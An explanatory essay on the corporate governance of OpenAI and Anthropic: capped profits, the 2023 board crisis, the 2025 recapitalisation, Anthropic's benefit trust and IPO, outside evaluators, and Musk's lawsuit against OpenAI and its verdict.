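In March 2019 OpenAI created a company under its nonprofit. Investors and employees could own stakes in the company, but OpenAI capped their returns. The cap for the first investors was 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. The nonprofit would get anything above that. Few startup investments return 100 times the money, so the cap would matter mainly if AGI produced more wealth than any company had ever made.

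The nonprofit's board governed the company. Its directors chose new directors and could remove one another, and investors had no vote. Only a minority of directors could own stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI warned investors that its duty to the Charter came before their returns, and advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

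Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023, without getting a seat on the board. Its licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. On paper, the directors could therefore deny their largest investor access to AGI. But Microsoft supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained its models, and the employees' stakes would be worth much less if the company stopped growing.

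### The board that dismissed Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. They had the legal power to dismiss him but gave staff and investors almost no explanation.

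Within three days Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it, although he had voted for the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The board approached Anthropic about a merger, without success. On the night of 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back, and only D'Angelo kept his seat.

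In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever warned Musk that people's ability to leave would matter less as AGI approached. In 2023, however, the staff's ability to leave OpenAI mattered more than the directors' votes, and it protected the chief executive. Staff could leave easily because Microsoft offered them the same work with the same computers. This also weakened the board's last resort, which was to let the company collapse. Toner reportedly told OpenAI's executives that a collapse could be consistent with the company's mission, which was a fair reading of the Charter, but most of the staff would then have continued their work at Microsoft without a nonprofit overseeing them.

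It is unclear whether financial interests overrode safety concerns in this case. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for the new board, attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct had not required his dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly misled the board, including about safety processes. Whatever its reasons, the board failed to remove Altman, and it would probably have had just as much trouble removing a chief executive it considered reckless.

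### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit would own some of the shares and run charitable projects, but it would no longer oversee the business. OpenAI argued that its rivals were investing hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than donations could raise, and that investors would supply such sums only in return for conventional equity. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, then agreed to lead a $40 billion funding round but reserved the right to invest much less if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

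Opponents appealed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Later that month former OpenAI employees joined AI researchers and legal scholars in an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*. They argued that control of the company was the nonprofit's most valuable asset, because the nonprofit existed to make sure that AGI benefits humanity and no number of shares would let it do that if it couldn't direct the company. Meta, a competitor of OpenAI, had also asked California to block the plan.

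In May, OpenAI reversed course and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control of the new corporation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes this change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI still rejected its critics' account of its motives. Ten days after the reversal, its lawyers told California in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition advanced "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

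Later fundraising tested OpenAI's argument about capital. In February 2026 it raised $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank while the nonprofit was still formally in control. OpenAI was right that it needed investors, since no donor had ever offered a comparable sum. But the investors evidently did not require the nonprofit to give up control. They may have cared more about the cap on their returns, which OpenAI removed. They may also have concluded from the events of 2023 that the nonprofit was unlikely to use its control against them.

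### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new corporation. Microsoft received 27%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, but it gave up its claim to everything above the old caps. It is probably better off if OpenAI becomes a successful technology company, but worse off if AGI produces the extraordinary wealth that OpenAI designed the caps for.

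Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Kathy Jennings, the state's attorney general, reviewed the plan for more than a year and hired an investment bank to examine its terms. California set out its own conditions in its Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The table lists the main conditions from the two documents and the limits on each.

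| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| The foundation alone appoints the corporation's directors, and can remove them | This lasts only while the foundation holds its special Class N shares, which its board may choose to give up |
| On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission | On other matters they may weigh shareholders' returns |
| The foundation's safety committee can halt a release, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it | Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the corporation's board |
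| The corporation needs the foundation's approval to change its mission or sell itself | The same people may be on both sides of the decision |
| California gets 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control or mission | Notice is not a veto, though the attorney general could go to court |

The overlap between the boards is the most serious weakness. When the recapitalisation took effect, all of the foundation's directors except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the corporation's board. Kolter can attend that board's meetings and receives the same information as its members. A second foundation director had to leave the corporation's board within a year. The others could still have to review, as foundation directors responsible for the mission, decisions they had made as directors of the corporation. California requires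 them to take annual training on the difference between the two roles, which the corporation's own compliance chief and outside lawyers provide.

CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported critics' complaints that the agreement had many loopholes. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board did try to use its control in November 2023, but it lost that control within days, which supports Weissman's conclusion.

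The agreement improves on the 2019 structure in one way, because California can enforce its conditions in court and OpenAI cannot end it without the state's consent. This protects the mission even if every director wants to disregard it. However, the attorney general also answers to voters who want OpenAI's jobs and taxes, and the first condition in California's memorandum is that OpenAI keep its headquarters in the state.

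Business contracts may restrict OpenAI as much as any of these conditions. In its deal with Microsoft, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of cloud services, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an independent panel verified AGI, whichever came first. The nonprofit's board thus lost its sole authority to declare that OpenAI had reached AGI. The board's safety committee can still stop a release, but OpenAI would have to keep paying for its computers while a profitable model sat unused.

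### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and in 2023 it added an outside trust to hold it to its purpose. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the company gave the trust special Class T shares that let the trustees elect a growing number of directors. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and serve one-year terms. Anthropic says that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company.

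Directors chosen by the trust became a majority of the board in April 2026, when Anthropic announced the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. They lost it the next month, when another of them, Jay Kreps, resigned. The forum user loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found the seat still empty on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Amodei, as chief executive, able to break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Anthropic had not taken the majority away, and the trustees could have restored it by filling the seat, but they went months without doing so.

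The trust may also be easier to override than it looks. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* disclosed that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that outsiders could not judge the trust's strength without reading the trust agreement. The trust exists to act against people with enormous financial incentives, and a badly drafted agreement could unintentionally leave it powerless to do so. Anthropic had still not published the agreement by early October 2026, as loops complained.

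### Going public

Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had confidentially filed draft papers for an initial public offering. In September it asked shareholders to give its seven founders a combined 50.1% of the votes on most corporate matters, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). It went public in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

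Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its disclosure document for investors, describes how voting power is divided. The trust elects and removes a majority of the directors. A company owned by the founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. If the founders can't reach a majority, that share's votes follow the public shareholders' votes. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

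The founders' voting power depends little on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each has about 240 million ordinary shares, and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of Anthropic. By those figures, the seven founders together own roughly 10% of the company. If they give away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged, they will own about 2% but keep 50.1% of the votes. Anthropic warns in the filing that public shareholders generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote.

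Anthropic's structure protects its mission well against investors but much less well against its founders. If shareholders want to sell a profitable model that the founders consider dangerous, the founders can ignore them. If the founders want to sell the model and the trust's directors object, the directors can outvote them on the board and could replace the chief executive. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if employees, who have a special class of voting shares, side with them. The decision would then rest with employees who have much of their wealth in Anthropic stock, much as it rested with OpenAI's staff in 2023.

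The trustees have power over the board, but Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the filing also denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. The four trustees in office in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks this group looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic also used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the board's nominating committee.

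| | OpenAI, 2019 to 2025 | OpenAI since October 2025 | Anthropic since going public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the directors? | The nonprofit's board chose its own members | The foundation's board, which chooses its own members | The trust appoints a majority; the founders can decide the rest |
| Who can remove them? | The nonprofit's board | The foundation's board | The trust can remove its own appointees; the founders' votes decide on the rest |
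| What if money and purpose conflict? | The mission came first | Only the mission counts on safety; directors may balance interests elsewhere | Directors balance shareholders' returns, the people affected and the public benefit |

OpenAI's directors may not consider shareholders' returns when making safety decisions, which makes its rule on safety stricter than Anthropic's. But Anthropic's oversight is more independent, because its trustees do not run the company.

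### The pause Anthropic no longer promises

Neither structure prevented the companies from weakening promises they had made outside their corporate charters. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training of more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Kaplan said that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors pressed ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic would issue regular reports on risks, publish a plan for safety work, and consider delaying development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

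Kaplan's argument is reasonable, but Anthropic also had competitors in 2023. A promise to pause matters most when rivals keep going, because that is when a developer has the most to lose by pausing. The board could amend the policy after consulting the trust, so the promise lasted only as long as Anthropic's leaders agreed with it.

Anthropic has since shown some restraint that it had not promised. In late October, Mowshowitz read its filing to mean that it would accept outside evaluators but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic postponed its next training run by at least six weeks without any agreement from its rivals. The delay counts in Anthropic's favour, but it depends on the judgment of the people who chose it, and they could reverse it at any time.

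### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. They also wrote that Anthropic had "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that served its own interests, and concluded that it was "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) called the signatories a "rare coalition".

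The coalition was broad. It included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants to stop the development of superintelligence. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin 2026) reported that it also included Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, a leading advocate of faster AI development. Some of the signatories run or helped found companies that compete with Anthropic or publish open models. People who disagree this much about AI can agree that a company's image is misleading, but they could not agree on what the company should do instead.

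The first accusation is largely accurate. Mowshowitz says that the business plan in Anthropic's filing centers on using AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. "Quietly" is an unfair description of the February change, which Anthropic announced and publicly defended. The statement is also hard to use to rank developers, because the signatories did not say which frontier developer was safer.

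Anthropic had already answered much of this. It has argued since 2023 that safety research needs frontier models, and that careful developers should not leave frontier development to others. KSL reports that the company's filing described its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That description does not answer the charge that they are amassing power, because the people seeking the power wrote it. Many of Anthropic's former allies no longer accept these answers. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

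Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, had gone further on 8 October, when he urged people who put safety first to leave frontier AI companies. If enough of them left, the companies would lose skills that are hard to replace and some of the credibility that helps them recruit, but the remaining staff might be less likely to object to a reckless decision. OpenAI's crisis suggests that employees can decide an outcome when they act together, though in that case they acted to keep their chief executive. People who leave may also create another competitor, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Bengio's advice would avoid that outcome only if the people who left did not start or join another frontier developer.

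### Evaluators inside the companies

Safety researchers have usually needed a job at a frontier developer to study its unreleased models. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to give outside researchers access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which would work within an agreed scope.

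| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What may they see? | METR's six staff have employee-like access; other evaluators see less | Whatever falls within each group's agreed scope |
| What may they publish? | METR's findings, without a veto by Anthropic but subject to narrow redactions | Their own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| What may they stop? | Nothing directly | Nothing directly |

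Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is accurate about access but not about authority. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, and the bank can't ask them to leave. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. If METR's staff found that a model was dangerous, they could tell the company and, within the limits on publication, the public, but they would have to rely on somebody else to act.

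Redactions could matter a good deal, as they did in METR's October assessment of Anthropic's research, where they hid most of the key evidence from readers. Evaluators also have a reason to be tactful, because they depend on the companies for future access.

Even so, this is probably the most useful of the recent changes. The directors who dismissed Altman complained that he had kept them poorly informed, and any body that oversees a mission has the same problem if it gets its information from the executives it supervises. Evaluators who reported directly to OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trustees would give those bodies an independent reason to use the powers they already have. A government could also require companies by law to give evaluators access, so that a company could not withdraw it after a bad report.

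### The missing comparison

As the stakes grew, OpenAI removed the limits on investors' profits and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. OpenAI did abandon its plan to end nonprofit control, but only after two public officials who could challenge it in court objected. This is some evidence that a mission binds a company more firmly when outsiders can enforce it. But it is only one case, and the foundation has not yet had to show that it will use the control it kept.

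It is much harder to tell whether the missions made the companies more careful than they would otherwise have been. That would require a comparison with a developer that had the same people, money and rivals but an ordinary legal form. Google DeepMind comes closest. Its leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal. DeepMind has kept publishing safety research and testing its models without that structure, which might suggest that legal form matters little, but its funding also differed. Google could pay for DeepMind's research out of its advertising profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic had to keep raising money from new investors.

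Musk's xAI began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation and had given up that status by May 2024, as CNBC later reported. Even a sharp change in its conduct afterwards would be weak evidence that the legal form had restrained it, because the company was so young and Musk dominated it in both periods.

Looking only at frontier developers could also make missions seem weaker than they are. A company that kept a promise to pause might fall behind and drop out of the group, leaving behind those that broke their promises. The record of the remaining companies would still be a fair guide to who is likely to be in control when AGI arrives.

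## Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and owned no part of the company, so he could not vote its leaders out. In 2024 he sued to enforce its mission, accusing them of turning a charity meant to keep AGI out of private hands into a business. He had to show that someone had broken a legal duty he was entitled to enforce, because courts don't hear complaints that the wrong people will control AGI. By the time the case went to trial, his lawyers based that duty on his donations.

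### The two lawsuits of 2024

Musk's first suit, filed in a California state court on 29 February 2024, centred on AGI. Musk alleged that he, Altman and Brockman had made a "Founding Agreement" to develop AGI through a nonprofit and share the technology openly. Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, and Musk claimed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, already was AGI. He asked the court to rule that it was, which would have required a judge to choose a definition of AGI when AI researchers had never agreed on one. There was also no signed contract called the Founding Agreement. Musk had pieced it together from emails and OpenAI's incorporation papers. He dropped the suit in June, a day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it.

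On 5 August he sued again, in federal court, with new claims, including fraud. In November he added Microsoft as a defendant and accused it and OpenAI of breaking antitrust law, partly by discouraging investors from funding rivals. His company xAI joined as a plaintiff, which made the case partly one AI developer's complaint against another.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 to block OpenAI's planned conversion while the case continued, but she offered an early trial. Fortune (2025) reported that she expected the case to depend on whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. That question was more favorable to Musk than his first suit had been. He had to show that he gave money for a particular purpose and that OpenAI's leaders used it for something else, but he no longer had to prove that any model was AGI.

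### The $97.4 billion bid

While Musk was asking the judge to stop the conversion, he tried to buy control of OpenAI. In February 2025 he and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including its control of the company. Altman turned the offer down publicly within hours, and the board rejected it unanimously a few days later.

Musk's lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI's board halted the conversion and preserved the charity's mission. Otherwise, they argued, the charity should get what an outside buyer would pay. Their argument had merit, because OpenAI's leaders were planning to compensate the nonprofit for giving up control, and people on both sides of that deal had reasons to keep the price low. But if the board had accepted Musk's bid, control over AGI would have passed from a nonprofit to a group led by one man who already owned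 a competitor. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that he was protecting AGI from private owners.

OpenAI countersued in April 2025, calling the bid a sham meant to disrupt its business. PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI's Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed* reports that Gonzalez Rogers found the counterclaims legally sufficient but left them for a later stage of the case. The bid played little part in the 2026 trial. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, Gonzalez Rogers called testimony about it a "waste of time" and rebuked one of Musk's lawyers for eliciting it.

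### Whether a donor could sue

In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to reject the main claims without a trial. It argued that Musk had no standing (the legal right to bring a claim) and that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. The judge refused on 15 January 2026 in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw, 2026).

Donors normally can't sue a charity over how it changes after they have given. The legal scholar Samuel Brunson told Fortune that a donor has to prove fraud at the time of the gift to get around this rule. Gonzalez Rogers read California law as more permissive and concluded that Musk could sue as the person who had created the alleged trust. Only the state's attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California until 1964, when the state's Supreme Court extended the right to people with a "sufficient special interest",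 such as trustees. In 2005 an appeals court let a donor sue over a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA, which had taken the money but failed to hire a qualified surgeon. The Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American law, excluded donors from those who could sue in its 1959 edition but included them in 2012.

OpenAI also argued that the money had not come from Musk directly. He had given it through YC.org, a charity linked to Altman's Y Combinator, and through donor-advised funds. These funds take ownership of a gift immediately, so the donor can claim a tax deduction, and later pass the money to charities the donor suggests. Gonzalez Rogers thought the indirect route made no difference, because the funds had done what Musk advised. Ruling otherwise would have made many charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

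The remaining question was whether a trust existed. A gift to a charity creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose rather than the charity's general purposes. OpenAI said Musk had simply supported its work, while Musk said he had given on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source. Gonzalez Rogers held that a condition could be specific even if it matched what the charity already intended to do. For example, money given to a hospital "to support medical research" can create a trust even though research is part of the hospital's ordinary work.

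The judge left a trial to establish whether Musk had attached the conditions. At this stage a judge has to read the evidence in the way most favourable to the side resisting dismissal, so her ruling meant only that Musk had a case worth hearing. His evidence for the open-source condition looks weak, because in January 2016 he had agreed with Sutskever that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to AGI. He had better evidence for the nonprofit condition. In September 2017 he refused to keep funding the lab unless the others committed themselves, and after they reassured him he kept paying its rent until 2020. But he had spent part of that summer negotiating to run a for-profit version himself.

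### What Musk had to prove

Gonzalez Rogers had already put the antitrust claims off to a later phase. Just before the trial, she split the remaining case again so that the court would consider liability first and remedies only if necessary, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*. The jury would advise her on liability, and she would make the final decision.

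Three claims reached the jury. The two fraud claims that had survived in January were not on the verdict form, so jurors did not have to decide whether Altman and Brockman had defrauded Musk. The table combines the jury instructions reported in Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans* (2026) with Chakraborty's account of the verdict form in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*.

| Claim | Defendants | What Musk had to prove | Too late if he knew, or should have known, of the claim before |
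|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI Foundation | He gave for a specific charitable purpose, and they departed from it | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | The same three and OpenAI's for-profit corporation | They gained at his expense, and it would be unjust for them to keep the gain | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting the breach | Microsoft | Microsoft actually knew of the breach and gave substantial help | 14 November 2021 |

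The dates differ because California law allows three years for the trust claims and two for this kind of unjust enrichment, and because Musk did not sue Microsoft until November 2024.

The claim against Microsoft was the hardest to prove because Musk had to show that the company had more than a vague suspicion that something was wrong. His best evidence was a March 2018 email in which Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, reacted to OpenAI's commercial plans. Scott wondered whether the big donors knew of the plans, and could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Gonzalez Rogers thought the email and later internal notes justified a trial. But Scott was guessing at what donors would want, which did not show that he knew they had attached binding conditions. One of Microsoft's lawyers told The American Lawyer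 (2026) that nobody had ever informed the company of any conditions and that its own extensive checks had found none.

### Musk's case

Jury selection began on 27 April 2026, and Musk testified the next day. He told jurors that the case was simple, because "it's not OK to steal a charity", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). His lawyers said he had given money and valuable services for the safe development of open-source AI that would benefit humanity and not enrich any individual.

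They dated the breach to 2023, when Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion and OpenAI gave it wider rights to the technology and a larger share of the profits. They also pointed to what insiders had gained. Brockman's stake was worth about $30 billion and Sutskever's about $7 billion, and OpenAI had made deals with companies in which Altman and Brockman had large investments. Musk wanted the court to remove both men and reverse the 2025 recapitalisation.

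Much of the trial concerned Altman's honesty. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that five witnesses described him as dishonest, and that he admitted having "told the occasional lie". Sutskever testified that he had spent months collecting evidence of what he considered a pattern of deception. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) quotes Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, telling jurors in his closing argument that if they did not believe Altman, the defendants could not win.

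That overstated how much depended on Altman, because a jury could distrust him and still find that Musk's gifts came without conditions or that Musk had sued too late. The evidence about Altman was more relevant to the wider dispute over AGI, since it gave people a reason not to rely on the word of anyone who runs a frontier developer, including Musk.

### OpenAI's case

OpenAI said that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. It said Musk had wanted a for-profit company in 2017 as long as he controlled it, left when the others refused, and sued only after founding a competitor. Its lead lawyer, William Savitt, said in his opening statement, "It's too late now to gin up something to harm a competitor" (quoted in Time, 2026).

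Musk stood to gain from winning, because xAI would have faced a much weaker rival if the court had removed Altman and undone the restructuring. But a plaintiff with a selfish motive can still have a valid claim, and the people defending OpenAI's structure also had billions of dollars at stake in it.

The company also said that it had spent Musk's money "exactly as intended", according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026), and that its foundation was now worth about $200 billion, making it one of the best-funded charities in the world. The foundation's wealth is a good answer to the complaint that humanity got nothing, but a weaker one to a donor who gave for a specific purpose. Someone who pays for a public museum might object if the trustees sold the collection to a company, even if the museum received valuable shares for it.

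Another of OpenAI's lawyers, Sarah Eddy, told jurors that no document and no other witness supported Musk. Shivon Zilis, the former go-between, did not corroborate his account of the founding commitments, according to The Next Web. But Brockman's journal gives Musk's account some support. Brockman had predicted in it that Musk could correctly call the others dishonest about their plans, and Gonzalez Rogers had relied on that entry when she sent the case to trial. Musk missed the closing arguments on 14 May because he was in Beijing with President Trump's delegation.

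### Testimony about control of AGI

In the trial's most direct statement about control, Altman testified, according to AP, that OpenAI was founded partly on the belief that no single person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents". This matches what Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk in 2017, so Altman did not invent the principle for the trial. It is also a respectable reason for having refused Musk's terms.

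OpenAI has had trouble meeting the same standard, as its board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023 showed. Because the directors cannot remove him in practice, he has much of the control that the founders said nobody should have, though he lacks the formal powers that Musk asked for.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for Musk about the advantage of arriving at AGI first. If that advantage is large, the first developer's identity and obligations matter a great deal, and a donor in 2016 would have had good reason to insist on strict conditions. But OpenAI would also have had good reason to take Microsoft's money, since a nonprofit that kept every promise but reached AGI second might have had no influence over it. Russell's testimony makes the dispute more important, but it doesn't help decide which side kept its word.

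### What Musk knew and when

OpenAI's lawyers cited Musk's earlier negotiations, in which he had wanted a for-profit company, as evidence that his claims had no merit and that he had known for years what OpenAI might become.

Musk testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled", and that he stopped his quarterly donations. Altman sent him the terms of the planned for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk answered neither, but after the announcement he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the new company. Microsoft's first investment was public by July 2019. In September 2020, after Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to the model GPT-3, Musk wrote on Twitter that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft". All of this happened before the earliest cut-off date.

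Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and had not told him the most important details. Altman wrote in March 2019 that investors understood they should "never expect a profit", but the cap on their total returns was above $250 billion. OpenAI had also moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into the for-profit company. In January Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the cap or the transfer. Musk said the first two Microsoft deals, in 2019 and 2021, had not seemed a problem to him, but Molo said the third was a different matter.

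This is a reasonable account of how a donor might tolerate a small commercial arm and later object when it absorbed the charity. But the time limit for suing starts once someone has enough information that a reasonable person would investigate and discover the claim, even if they don't yet know everything. Nearly four years before he filed the federal case, Musk had publicly accused OpenAI of being captured by Microsoft, which he later sued for its role in that capture. He also had the money and contacts to find out more.

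Piedmont Exedra observed that the defendants' position was also awkward, because they had to argue that Musk should have noticed the alleged wrong long ago while insisting that they had done nothing wrong. The two arguments are compatible, though, because Musk could have known all the relevant facts by 2020 even if none of them amounted to a breach.

### The verdict

On 18 May the nine jurors deliberated for under two hours and unanimously found that Musk had brought the trust and unjust-enrichment claims too late. Gonzalez Rogers was already holding a hearing on possible remedies when the jury finished, according to Michigan Public (2026). She adopted the finding as the court's own and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said there was a "substantial amount of evidence" for the finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot", as quoted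 by Goldman (2026) in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

The jurors answered only two of the eight questions on the verdict form. Because they answered yes to both, the form's instructions required them to skip the rest. Neither the jurors nor the judge decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, or whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) incorrectly describes the verdict as a finding that OpenAI and its leaders did not breach the trust, a question the jury never reached.

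The court also did not rule on Musk's motives. The verdict form included questions on two further defences, that he had delayed unreasonably to the defendants' harm and that his own misconduct should bar his claims, but the jury left both unanswered. The verdict does not show that OpenAI kept its promises or that Musk sued only to hurt a competitor.

### The disputed sums

Reports of the case give different figures for Musk's donations. Judge Gonzalez Rogers put the total at about $38 million, including $12.7 million in rent for OpenAI's offices between 2016 and 2020. The remaining $25 million or so equals about five of his quarterly payments of $5 million. The Next Web gives $44 million for 2015 to 2017, and in 2025 Fortune put the total at about $45 million. The rent can't explain the gap, since the judge's lower figure already includes it. Her figure is the safest to use because she itemised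 it and treated it as undisputed.

Reports also differ on how much Musk sought. In January 2026 his damages expert estimated that OpenAI and Microsoft had gained between $79 billion and $134 billion from his contributions, and The Next Web uses the top of that range. Goldman and Michigan Public give $150 billion, while Axios reports that Musk's side put the potential damages in the hundreds of billions. All of these figures are claims by Musk's side, and no court assessed them.

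Even $134 billion is about 3,500 times what Musk gave. The figure is so large because he asked the defendants to hand over their gains, which can far exceed a plaintiff's losses. He asked for the money to go to OpenAI's nonprofit rather than to himself.

### Why donors' conditions and dates decided the case

Charity law protects a donor's charitable purpose even if another purpose would do more good. If Musk had proved that open source was a condition of his gifts, he could have asked the court to enforce it even if publishing OpenAI's models had become dangerous. A donor who had given money on condition that OpenAI keep its technology secret could, in principle, have enforced that too. Courts can sometimes modify a charitable purpose that has become impossible or impractical, but they start from what the donor wanted.

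The strict time limit is justified because witnesses forget and other people make plans on the assumption that nobody will undo an old transaction. Microsoft says it has invested more than $100 billion in OpenAI, and thousands of people took jobs there during the time Musk could have sued. A deadline protects Microsoft and these employees whether or not the original decision was right. It works less well for AGI, because the consequences of changing a charity's structure may become clear only when AGI is close, long after the deadline.

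A trial is also a poor way to choose between concentrated and distributed control. The case concerned one company, a dispute between two of its founders, and the remedies Musk had requested. The judge could not decide how many AGI developers the United States should have, or give the public a vote. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the trial was a reminder of how strongly a very small group of people, and "their personal rivalries", still shape AI's future. A victory for Musk would have shifted power within that group and perhaps strengthened OpenAI's nonprofit, but it would not have given outsiders a permanent say.

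### Who else could sue

OpenAI's stated beneficiary is humanity, but a member of the public cannot sue on that basis alone. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can sue on the public's behalf without donating anything, and they can object to a change before it happens. California's attorney general also has ten years to sue over a breach of a charitable trust, compared with Musk's three, so a claim about the 2019 transfer of staff and technology could remain open until 2029.

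California's attorney general declined to join Musk's suit, and California and Delaware both accepted the 2025 recapitalisation on conditions. Having accepted it, they would find it difficult to argue that the new structure was itself a breach. They could still go to court if OpenAI broke the conditions, for example by letting shareholders' returns influence a safety decision. The agreements may therefore restrain OpenAI more than the trial did, but only if officials are willing to enforce them against one of the most valuable companies in the country.

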